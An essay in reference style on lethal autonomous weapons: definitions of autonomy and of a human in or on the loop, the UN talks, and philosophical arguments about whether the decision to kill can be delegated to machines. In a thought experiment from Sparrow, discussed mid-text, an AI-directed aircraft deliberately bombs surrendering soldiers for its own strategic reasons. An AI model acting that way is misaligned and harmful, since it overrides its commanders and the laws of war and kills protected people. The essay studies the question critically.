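# Human decision-making in war: whether the power to choose can be handed to machines

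## What do command, delegation and autonomy mean in war?

Armed forces increasingly use machines to find and attack targets. Some software searches satellite images and proposes what to strike. Some weapons, once launched, search an area and attack what they find there. Many ethicists, churches, governments and soldiers hold that the decision to use force in war belongs to human beings, and that nobody can hand it to a machine, however capable. Some add that people who try to do so become subordinate to machines. Critics answer that a machine might choose better than a frightened soldier, or that the objection is based on a wrong description of what machines do. Governments have argued about the matter at the United Nations since 2014, and much of the argument depends on a few words that the parties use in different senses.

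### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law, and personal autonomy still has roughly that meaning. It is the capacity to set one's own aims and rules and to act on one's own judgement. A conscript who refuses an order to fire on a crowd exercises it, and so does one who thinks the order over and obeys.

For engineers, by contrast, autonomy is a system's ability to compute and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction, within rules that people wrote. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy in this sense because it finds its own way round the furniture, though it can't judge whether the floor should be clean. A machine can also be autonomous in some functions and not in others. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon's work into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility.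 A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person picks its target. In Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, only the targeting is autonomous, and it is done by motion detectors.

Because "autonomous" can describe both a weapon that operates by itself and one that makes its own decisions, it is easy to treat the first as the second, and official texts have done so. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions from states and international bodies. NATO's describes a system that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals". A British definition requires the system to understand what a commander intends and why. Israel's delegation objected to this language in 2018, arguing that people always make the decisions and that weapons are only ever "decided upon".

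The slide leads to two opposite mistakes. Some readers may take the phrase to mean personal autonomy and suppose that a weapon can share the blame with the officer who launched it. Others may rightly see that no weapon sets its own aims, but wrongly conclude that autonomous weapons do not exist and need no rules. Israel's correction is sound, but it can also mislead. That the weapon did not decide does not mean a person chose the particular target. The officer may have decided only that the weapon would hit something fitting a description.

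Writers also disagree about how to distinguish "autonomous" from "automatic" and "automated". In the usage that Firlej and Taeihagh report, an automatic machine gives a simple mechanical response, an automated one follows more complex rules, and only a machine that can learn is autonomous, though many real machines fall in between. Taddeo and Blanchard set a lower threshold. They count a system as autonomous if it can change its own internal state in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention, even if its rules are fixed. A landmine is automatic because it does nothing until somebody steps on it. A system that can also change its own rules is adaptable, and adaptability is what makes a weapon hard to predict. Even an adaptable system falls well short of personal autonomy, since people still choose what it learns from and what counts as success.

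### Command, delegation and tasks

Command is the legal authority to decide and give orders, together with the duty to answer for the result. For example, a battalion commander can order an attack, and a court can ask her to account for it if it was unlawful.

In delegation of authority, a commander gives a defined part of his authority to a lower commander. A company commander who receives this authority uses his own judgement within its limits and is responsible for his decisions. His superior remains responsible for them too, and armies commonly teach that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. Task assignment gives a person or a machine a job but no authority. In this sense, a private ordered to watch a road and the motion sensor beside her both have a task.

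Everyday speech blurs the difference, because people say they "delegate" to both colleagues and spreadsheets. This is harmless unless someone infers that authority has moved along with the work. The name of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command could invite the same mistake. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the next steps for the organisation, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. In its name, "autonomous" refers to the machines and "command" to a military organisation, so the name doesn't give the machines authority over anyone.

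A commander's decision about an attack also has parts. Target choice is deciding which person or object to attack, and method choice is deciding which weapon to use, when and how. A person can choose the target and leave much of the method to a machine, and many existing weapons work this way.

### Weapons, advice and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording derives from a US Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human", but also that its new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it might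 appear.

Semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, are those the Department intends to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may track a target, time its own shot and steer itself to the target. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, illustrates the difference with a fire-and-forget missile. Nobody guides the missile after launch, but a person has chosen its target. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon chooses a general class of targets over a wide area, but not which of them it will strike.

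The Department considers a person's choice specific enough if it is a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if it is a particular model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a less clear case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt the tanks one by one are still attacking the group that the commander chose.

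Soldiers and scholars often describe the person's place by reference to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. Cottier distinguishes these positions:

- **In the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that a person has decided to engage.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, while a person watches and can halt it. At least 30 countries have defensive systems of this kind, for attacks that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.
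- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets, and no operator can intervene.

A weapon with a person on the loop is still an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The person's role does not depend on the hardware alone. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, operators in the field had to approve or abort each attack, which puts them in the loop. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 maintains that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya led some analysts to think it had attacked retreating forces without a data link to anyone. The manufacturer disputes this.

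Taddeo and Blanchard conclude from cases like these that autonomy and human control are not opposites. Human control means the conditions under which a person's judgement actually determines how force is used. People can exercise it before launch, by limiting the area, the duration and the kinds of target. It can also be absent even when a person presses the button. Firlej and Taeihagh record that American diplomats made this point in the UN talks, arguing that an operator who approves a weapon's recommendations by reflex exercises little judgement. This is partly why American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control".

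A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who makes the formal decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when designers built them from intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for instance, takes in feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings, and language models search text for clues to an enemy's location or intent. Palantir says users can also set conditions for automatic alerts and ask questions in plain English.

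Wood and colleagues describe this work using the American colonel John Boyd's cycle, in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Decision-support software does much of the observing and orienting and can rank the options for a decision, but it does not carry out the action. They complain that the label "AI" lumps such software together with autonomous weapons, so that people carry objections from one to the other without checking that they fit. For example, the fear that a tired officer will approve a bad recommendation is a serious concern about MetaConstellation, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that makes no recommendations. The two categories may not stay separate, however. Just Security describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which software would plan, test and carry out several steps in a row, and finds no obvious place for it in the Pentagon's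 scheme.

### Whom the law binds

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all these systems. The debate centers on three of its duties. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Precautions in attack require feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

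Cottier thinks a well-designed weapon aimed solely at military targets could satisfy the duty of distinction. But he regards proportionality as a judgement about values in a particular situation, which no count of casualties can replace, and he concludes that some human control is indispensable. To take precautions, he adds, users must be able to foresee how the weapon will behave, because otherwise they cannot adjust or cancel its effects.

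All of these duties bind people and states. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. The American directive likewise requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the law of war. If someone commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, Cottier writes, that person is the perpetrator and the weapon is the tool; the state is also responsible for the violation. Because a machine has no legal duties, the common question of whether a weapon "complies with the law" is imprecise. It should be whether people can meet their own duties while using the weapon. A defender of autonomous weapons can still argue that an officer fulfils the duty of distinction by launching a machine that sorts targets well.

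### What a ban would cover

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Taddeo and Blanchard compare twelve definitions, which differ most in how much a weapon must do to qualify. Under a broad definition, a weapon qualifies if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, while a narrow one requires a more advanced ability, such as altering its own mission.

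The Israeli Harpy shows what hangs on this. It is a drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. People decide to send it out against radars, and nobody picks the individual radar. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous on the Pentagon's definition. Applying the wording of some of the others gives these results:

| Definition | What a weapon must do or be | Harpy |
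|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Select and engage targets, once activated, without further human intervention | Covered |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Search for, select and attack targets without human intervention | Covered |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | Understand a commander's intent and the reasons for it | Not covered |
| France, 2016 | Be a future system with no link to the chain of command, most likely able to learn | Not covered |
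| China, 2018 | Be lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations | Not covered |

A ban based on the Red Cross's definition would therefore outlaw a weapon more than thirty years old, along with many of the defensive systems that people now supervise on the loop. If the ban used China's definition instead, it would cover no weapon that anyone is known to have. It would probably not cover even the V2U, a Russian munition from 2025 that reportedly finds and attacks targets without an operator, as long as the V2U stayed within its assigned mission.

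Critics suspect that states favour narrow definitions because they rule out so little. The British campaign group Article 36 observed that the United Kingdom's promise not to develop autonomous weapons, as it narrowly defines them, could "appear progressive without actually applying any constraint". China's own army had used a far wider definition in 2011, covering any weapon that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. But a narrow definition has the advantage of singling out the weapons that would be hardest to test and predict, and Taddeo and Blanchard grant that it might let regulation get ahead of the technology. The French Defence Ethics Committee also reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation.

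A broad definition does not commit anyone to a broad ban. The Red Cross chose its wording so that people could examine real weapons and ask what makes some of them acceptable. In the same spirit, Taddeo and Blanchard offer a definition meant to be neutral between the camps. It covers systems able to "identify, select or attack" a target unaided. The "or" may be a mistake, because read literally it would include homing missiles whose targets a person chose.

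### How the debate began

Scholars were already debating the ethics of autonomous weapons in the 2000s, but governments and campaigners took up the matter in the same week of November 2012. On 19 November Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which argued against "killer robots". The first American directive, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed for the Department of Defense (2012), took effect on 21 November. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, adopted the American definition in a report. That month the advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which required operators to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, start each attack by a deliberate act, and answer for the outcome. Later in 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed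 to hold expert talks, which began the following year. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

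## Why might the power to decide on killing be impossible to hand over?

Campaigners for a treaty often sum up their case by saying that nobody can hand a machine the decision to take a life. People who say this may mean at least four different things, and a good argument for one may not prove the others.

### Four meanings of "non-transferable"

A power is non-transferable if its holder cannot validly pass it to anyone else, even by choice. The idea has a long history in the theory of inalienable rights. In *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman (2010) defines these as rights that people may not give up even if they consent. Ellerman's main example is the contract by which a free person sells himself into slavery. Roman law let anyone over twenty arrange his own sale and share the price. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reasoned that if one person could do this, a whole people could give itself to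 a ruler.

On the strictest meaning, the transfer can't happen. Ellerman takes this view of the slavery contract in another essay, also titled *Inalienable Rights*, arguing that a person can obey a master but cannot transfer responsible action to him. Whatever the contract says, the man who carries out the master's orders still acts on his own judgement, and a court that treats him as a mere instrument is pretending. An officer who tried to transfer her own judgement to a machine would fail for the same reason.

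A power can also be non-transferable in the sense that handing it over is possible but wrong. A juror can settle a verdict by tossing a coin, but doing so wrongs the defendant even if the verdict is correct. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, gives milder examples from private life. A computer might choose a better present for a friend or finish the crossword faster, but people should do these things themselves.

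When people say the power to decide on killing can't be handed over, they sometimes mean only that whoever hands it over stays responsible. The owner of a block of flats who lets an electrician choose the wiring still answers to the tenants if it catches fire. The owner has handed over the choice but can't use that as an excuse.

Or they may mean that a transfer is valid only as long as the giver can take the power back. Medieval lawyers disagreed about whether the Roman people had given their power to the emperor for good or had only granted him its use. Ellerman traces democratic theory to the second view. Kuflik argues similarly that a person can reasonably defer to a computer's greater expertise, but must check from time to time that it is working as authorised and be ready to revoke its authority.

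The differences matter for policy. If handing over the decision to kill is wrong, governments have a reason to prohibit weapons that require it. If the decision can be handed over but responsibility for it can't, they have a reason to prosecute officers whose weapons kill unlawfully, but not yet a reason to ban the weapons. If the transfer has to be revocable, a reliable way to recall the weapon might be enough. The claim that the transfer is impossible sounds the strongest but gives the least guidance, because a law can't usefully forbid what nobody can do. Its defenders need to add that an officer who can't hand over her judgement can still fail to use it.

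### Rousseau on power and will

The Genevan philosopher Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762, Book II, chapter 1) that a people can never give away its sovereignty, because "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will". A people can agree with what a ruler wants today, but it can't promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow, since his wishes may turn against its good. Rousseau thought it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future.

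Something similar seems true of a commander. When she launches a weapon that will search for radars, she passes on the power to destroy them, and she may fully endorse the strikes she expects. But if two hours later the weapon finds a transmitter on a hospital roof, she can't have wanted that particular strike at launch.

Rousseau, however, would not have applied the sentence to her, because his subject was a whole people making general laws. He denied that declaring war was an act of sovereignty, since it only applies the law to a particular case. He also held that the sovereign can confer the right to condemn a criminal but cannot exercise that right itself. So, on his account, the sovereign has to leave the decision to put a particular person to death to somebody else. He also allowed a ruler's commands to count as the people's will if the people are free to oppose them but stay silent,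 which comes close to saying that a transfer is valid while it is revocable. His sentence offers a useful analogy between a people's will and an officer's judgement, but it is not an authority against autonomous weapons.

### Asaro on the authority to start lethal force

In 2009 four academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks on banning armed autonomous machines. One of them, Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, supplied a principle on which to base a ban. The reasoning is roughly this:

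1. A use of lethal force in war is legitimate only if someone with the duty to do so has considered, on adequate information, whether to take the lives at stake.
2. A person who has that duty may pass it only to another responsible agent, whom she must then oversee.
3. An automated process is not a responsible agent.
4. So nobody can legitimately delegate to an automated process the authority to start lethal force.

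Asaro is claiming that the transfer is wrong. A government could certainly build the machine and switch it on.

The law on civilians who join in the fighting shows why Asaro thinks that killing requires consideration. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the Red Cross has published three tests for whether an act counts as direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A man who fires at soldiers from his doorway may be helping their enemy, or he may be defending his family from soldiers who have come to loot. If he is defending his family, his act fails the test of purpose and he keeps his protection. To tell which he is doing, someone has to understand his actions and the reasons for them.

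Asaro argues that a machine ought not to make the judgement to kill, however well it performs, and treats this moral question as separate from the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably. Even if a machine sorted civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would have it advise the soldier rather than decide. The argument is modelled on a court, where a defendant has the right to contest a rule, and its application to him, before people who can understand the objection. A program that always reached the correct verdict would still deprive him of that right. Having a person press the button is not enough, because she also needs time to deliberate, suitable training and relevant information, and must be accountable for what she decides.

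Asaro wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, but it is unclear what counts as one use. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) describes an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions and kills a soldier who was standing in the wrong place. Nobody had considered that soldier in particular. If legitimacy requires attention to each person, most artillery fire has always been illegitimate. If attention to the attack as a whole is enough, an officer who studies an area, confirms that it holds no civilians and sends in a weapon that destroys radars may have considered everything that anyone could demand. Asaro could answer that the gunner at least considers a particular place at a particular moment, while someone who releases a weapon over a province for a week has no definite situation in mind. That seems right, but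 the principle then only limits how loosely a person may decide, and some autonomous weapons would fall within that limit.

The argument from existing law is weaker. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions assumed that combatants would be human because all combatants were, but that assumption doesn't amount to a prohibition. Asaro says the law implicitly requires human judgement and wants a treaty to make the requirement explicit.

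### Deciding in advance

MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, attacks the idea that human judgement has to come just before the killing. A person can judge carefully at launch and then deliberately leave the weapon alone. MacIntosh imagines a decision-maker who wants to respect the laws of war and who chooses the action with the highest "moral expected utility". For each action *a*, she multiplies the moral value *V* of every possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

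*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *V*(*o*)

The person deciding whether to launch a weapon has to compare keeping the power to reconsider with her other options, and keeping it may be worse. Suppose that a radio link would let an operator stop a wrongful strike in one of every hundred launches, but that in three of every hundred the enemy would break into the link and turn the weapon on civilians. If the two kinds of strike are equally bad, she should launch without the link, though she should keep it if the figures are reversed.

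MacIntosh describes about a dozen situations in which second thoughts do more harm than good. An officer may judge best while she is planning, and expect to be confused or tempted later. A threat may deter only if the enemy believes that nobody will call the weapon back. Some weapons allow no second thoughts, since no one can recall a fired bullet. If several operators each launch a drone at the same target, each may recall her own when she learns that it will be the one that kills, and the mission fails. The clearest case is an aircraft carrier whose defences shoot down anything overhead that does not identify itself as civilian, starting with whatever is large, fast and close. Nothing else has a legitimate reason to be there, so the decision to switch the system on already settles each case.

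An officer who learns that far more people will die than she predicted should still reconsider, and perhaps abort. But in MacIntosh's view, she shouldn't reconsider just because she feels the pity that she foresaw and allowed for at the start. MacIntosh considers an objection, taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that someone about to kill may discover that any death is worse than she had understood. MacIntosh answers that people who already know the horror of killing can reasonably expect to learn nothing new. Others, on this view, can learn afterwards by visiting the scene and interviewing witnesses, but that is of little use to the person who died.

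The defence succeeds against Asaro for weapons like the carrier's. Practically anything that fits the description is a lawful target, so the officer has already considered everything that a later decision-maker would. The defence weakens as the description covers more things that aren't lawful targets. If an officer decides in advance that a weapon should attack anyone with a rifle in a certain valley, she has judged a rule, but nobody has judged whether it fits the shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves. MacIntosh holds that a delay of seconds and a delay of years differ only in degree. That may be right, but over a year the facts drift a long way from what the officer knew. MacIntosh in effect concedes this when discussing landmines, holding that laying them is acceptable in principle but that it is a mistake to do so with no plan for disarming them when the war ends.

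MacIntosh also imagines a machine so sophisticated that a person could let it decide whether anyone has to die at all. This changes the defence, because the person now decides only that the machine will choose, rather than deciding in advance who should die. MacIntosh justifies this by the precedent of commanders who leave such choices to subordinates, and had earlier likened deploying a robot to deputing a soldier whom one does not directly control (MacIntosh 2016). The precedent helps only if the machine shares whatever makes it legitimate to delegate to a subordinate. Asaro denies that it does, holding that a machine is not a responsible agent.

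### Leveringhaus on the power to refrain

Leveringhaus objects to autonomous killing without supposing that the machine ever receives the decision. In *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016), Leveringhaus describes such weapons as executors of targeting decisions that their human programmers made. The wrong lies in replacing human agency with artificial agency, and the 2022 chapter explains what goes missing. Soldiers have often held their fire when they had orders to shoot. The argument can take this form:

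1. A human being with orders to kill can still refuse, right up to the moment of firing.
2. A weapon with no operator in or on the loop will attack once it has picked a target within its programming, and nobody can then revise the decision.
3. It is morally valuable that someone can revise a decision to kill, even when the killing would be permissible.
4. So anyone who replaces the human being with such a weapon gives up something of value, and needs a strong justification.

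Leveringhaus argues that rights are only part of morality, so the claim about value (premise 3) can hold even though enemy soldiers have no right to be spared under the usual rules of war. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier lighting a cigarette may lawfully shoot him, but pity may still be a good reason not to. Because no right is at stake, saving enough lives could outweigh the loss, and Leveringhaus grants that the argument does not make autonomous killing categorically impermissible.

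Some critics think the argument comes too late because existing weapons already leave people little real choice. During NATO's air war over Kosovo, pilots released their bombs from 15,000 feet at coordinates that others had given them, and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus answers that a pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon removes the opportunity to decide. If operators of established weapons have almost no real chance to intervene, then those weapons are worse than people have assumed.

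MacIntosh's cases are harder to answer. Someone who can refrain from killing can also lose their nerve when the killing is necessary, and a bullet, like an autonomous weapon, cannot be recalled. But little can change in the second before a bullet lands, whereas an autonomous weapon may circle for hours while the soldiers below surrender or refugees arrive among them. The longer it searches, the more can happen that a person might have had reason to respond to. Leveringhaus's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for a long time. A dependable recall link would largely answer it, because Leveringhaus accepts that an operator who can override the weapon retains some agency. The argument is in effect that people should remain able to reverse a decision to kill.

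The power to refrain is different from responsibility. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, retells a thought experiment by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Scientists secretly put a chip in a man's brain so they can make him shoot his victim if he wavers. He shoots without wavering. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully to blame. If Frankfurt is right, an officer who launches a weapon she can't recall gives up the chance to show mercy but is no less responsible for what follows.

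### Sparrow on who answers for the dead

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, approaches the matter through a war crime. A column of enemy soldiers has laid down its weapons, and an aircraft under the direction of an advanced artificial intelligence bombs the men anyway. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and acted for a reason, perhaps because prisoners are costly to guard or because a massacre would frighten other troops. A human pilot would face trial. Sparrow asks who should face it here, and concludes that nobody fairly could:

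1. Fighting a war justly requires that people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. They cannot justly hold programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. They cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible for it.
4. They cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

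If premises 2 to 5 are true, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone has suffered harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004.

Sparrow begins with the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, a buyer who uses it anyway takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

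The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for blame. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because an officer accepts that risk when ordering fire. Sparrow accepts the same reasoning for an autonomous weapon that is merely unreliable. But makers advertise autonomous weapons as smart and able to choose their own targets. If a weapon really chooses, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and she would take the blame for actions she did not control.

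The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding it responsible means being able to punish it, and Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and if they would owe it recompense should it prove innocent. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person. Its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so the army would no longer have its reason for building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

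Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war mainly because respect requires it. He says an army that kills people when nobody could answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules of war also can only work if there are identifiable people to apply them to. Sparrow tolerates accidents as exceptions, but objects to weapons that by their nature typically leave nobody to blame. Ordinary fire-and-forget missiles raise no new problem on this view.

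Leveringhaus rejects the argument for several reasons. Whether a killing is permissible may depend on what the target has done to become liable to attack, not on whether the killer is a responsible agent. States can make amends even when no commander is at fault, as the United States did when it compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. Officers who launch a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably choose to impose that risk on everyone nearby.

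The point about risk removes much of the responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon often commits atrocities, officers will know it, and launching it is reckless. If the weapon has been thoroughly tested and commits them very rarely, an atrocity begins to resemble the accidents that Sparrow tolerates. But the machine still bombed the men in the column knowing that they had surrendered. If the officer took only a reasonable risk, he can answer for that risk, but nobody is guilty of the massacre.

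Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, share Sparrow's view that someone must answer for every action in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does in exchange for the prestige of the office. This answers the complaint that the arrangement is unfair to that person, since she agreed to the terms. Champagne and Tonkens show how someone could take on liability, as a guarantor does for a friend's loan. But the guarantor did not borrow the money, and it is doubtful that anyone can take on guilt by signing for it, for much the same reason that Ellerman thinks nobody can sign away responsible action.

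In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke locates responsibility in the chain of command, which divides it among many people. Schieman finds this prospect more frightening than Sparrow's, because many people might come to share the blame for wrongful killings by machines acting on their behalf.

### Tool or agent?

The philosopher Michael Robillard has argued since 2017 that the gap is an illusion. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), writers such as Sparrow imagine something incoherent, a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, restates the case as a dilemma. With a small addition about the transfer of decisions, it applies to Asaro as well as to Sparrow:

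1. Either the weapon is a genuine agent that makes decisions, or it is not.
2. If it is not, no decision has passed to it, and the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible for the harm it does, unless the harm was a pure accident.
3. If it is, it bears responsibility for its own decisions, and it has rights or at least interests.
4. So no decision ever passes to something that cannot answer for it.

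Robillard believes that real autonomous weapons are tools, but concedes that this could be wrong. On this view, what the weapons do is the physical expression of their programmers' collective intention. Robillard's earlier post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), compares such a weapon to an institution. Robillard holds that if a set of procedures leads to a wrongful death, it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carried them out. Robillard also thinks that talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous because it encourages designers and officers to believe that they are not responsible.

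Sparrow's paper already contains a possible counterexample to the claim that whatever decides is responsible (premise 3). A child soldier makes real decisions that the adults who armed him do not control, yet he doesn't understand enough about what he is doing to deserve punishment. This is so even if he is reliable, and a child assassin might be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to be in the same position, too independent for their commanders to be responsible for what they do, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Robillard could reply that the adults are responsible, and most people do blame the warlord for sending the child. But it is less clear that they can blame him for each shot as they would blame an adult who fired it.

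Zárdai accepts a dilemma much like Robillard's and argues that both options count against the weapons. If machines lack capacities much like ours, they can't make moral judgements or answer for them, and should not select human targets. If they have such capacities, it would be cruel to create them only to send them out to kill and die. The argument about humanlike machines is persuasive, but the argument about machines without such capacities assumes what Robillard disputes. A rifle can't answer for anything either, and that is acceptable as long as the person holding it can. Zárdai needs a further reason why a responsible agent must select the target.

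Asaro's argument can supply an objection that holds even if no authority is transferred. A juror who decides a case by tossing a coin gives the coin no authority, but the defendant can still complain that nobody judged his case. Similarly, a weapon may be a mere tool to which the officer has transferred nothing, and it may still be true that no one considered the people it killed. Robillard's dilemma, if it is sound, shows that the tool did not make the decision, but not that a person did. MacIntosh would add that sometimes a person did make it, when launching the weapon.

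Sparrow later conceded in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest argument from respect for the enemy depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, then whether its use is disrespectful depends on what people conventionally regard as respectful.

A reader commenting on Robillard's post pointed out that the dilemma also leaves a practical problem. The people who train a weapon's software, those who program it to fire and those who send it into battle may each contribute so little that investigators never establish who is to blame, even if somebody is.

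### From responsibility to choice

Sparrow and Robillard at least agree that a commander can't pass her responsibility to any machine that armies are likely to have soon. This doesn't show that she can't pass on the choice of whom to kill, because people can hand over a choice and still be responsible for it. An editor lets reporters choose their words and still answers for a libel. The trustee of a pension fund lets a manager pick the shares and still answers to the pensioners. The military maxim that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility makes sense only if she can hand over choices and remain responsible for them. Sparrow's argument even requires that the choice be handed over, because the responsibility gap he describes exists only if the weapon really chooses.

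Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the commander always remains responsible, and others that nobody is. An opponent can't use both arguments, because if the commander is always responsible, there is no gap in responsibility. A campaigner could reconcile them by saying that the commander is always legally liable even though no one is morally to blame, but then she has to explain why it is fair to punish him.

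To get from the claim about responsibility to the claim about choice, the argument needs another premise:

1. A commander cannot transfer responsibility for a killing.
2. Whoever is responsible for a killing must personally have chosen it.
3. So a commander cannot transfer the choice.

The missing premise is the one about personal choice (premise 2), and its "must" can be read in two ways. If it means that people are responsible only for deaths they chose, it is false, because an officer whose shells fall short is responsible for deaths she never chose, and so is a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. The premise is more plausible as a moral demand that nobody let a killing happen on her responsibility unless she has chosen it herself. But facts about who takes the blame can't justify that demand, so it needs a separate defence. Asaro would appeal to the consideration that people owe to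 those they kill, and Leveringhaus to the chance of mercy. Either would also have to specify how particular the choice must be, because a gunner who shells a trench chooses a place and a time but not the individual men in it.

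## How does giving a choice to a machine differ from delegating it to a subordinate?

Commanders routinely hand over choices about killing to captains, lieutenants and sergeants, and remain responsible for the results. If that is legitimate, anyone who objects to handing the same choices to a machine has to explain what the machine lacks.

### Mission command and its conditions

Most Western armies officially follow mission command, in which the superior states the aim and its purpose, and the subordinate chooses how to reach it. Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to hold a bridge until dawn so that a neighbouring brigade can withdraw. During the night the enemy starts crossing at a ford two miles upstream. An officer who knew only the order would stay at the bridge, but one who also knew its purpose would move troops to the ford without waiting for permission, because the withdrawal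 is in danger wherever the enemy crosses.

Mission command comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, generals there developed it mainly because armies had begun to move too fast, and over too great a distance, for one person to direct a battle. Colonel Boyd, who devised the decision cycle mentioned earlier, compared it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave him wide freedom over the means. NATO's definition refers to "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The article objects that every army leaves execution to the lower ranks, even the Russian army with its rigid orders from above, whereas under mission command subordinates also make decisions.

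A superior can reasonably leave decisions to someone else under four conditions:

- **Understanding of intent.** The subordinate grasps the purpose well enough to notice when the order no longer serves it.
- **Power to refuse.** The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) cites the French rules on this. Soldiers must obey, but superiors may not give unlawful orders and subordinates may not carry them out.
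- **Duty to report.** The superior learns what happened in time to correct it, or at least to answer for it.
- **Liability to punishment.** Under French law both the leader and those who execute the leader's decisions can face prosecution for war crimes.

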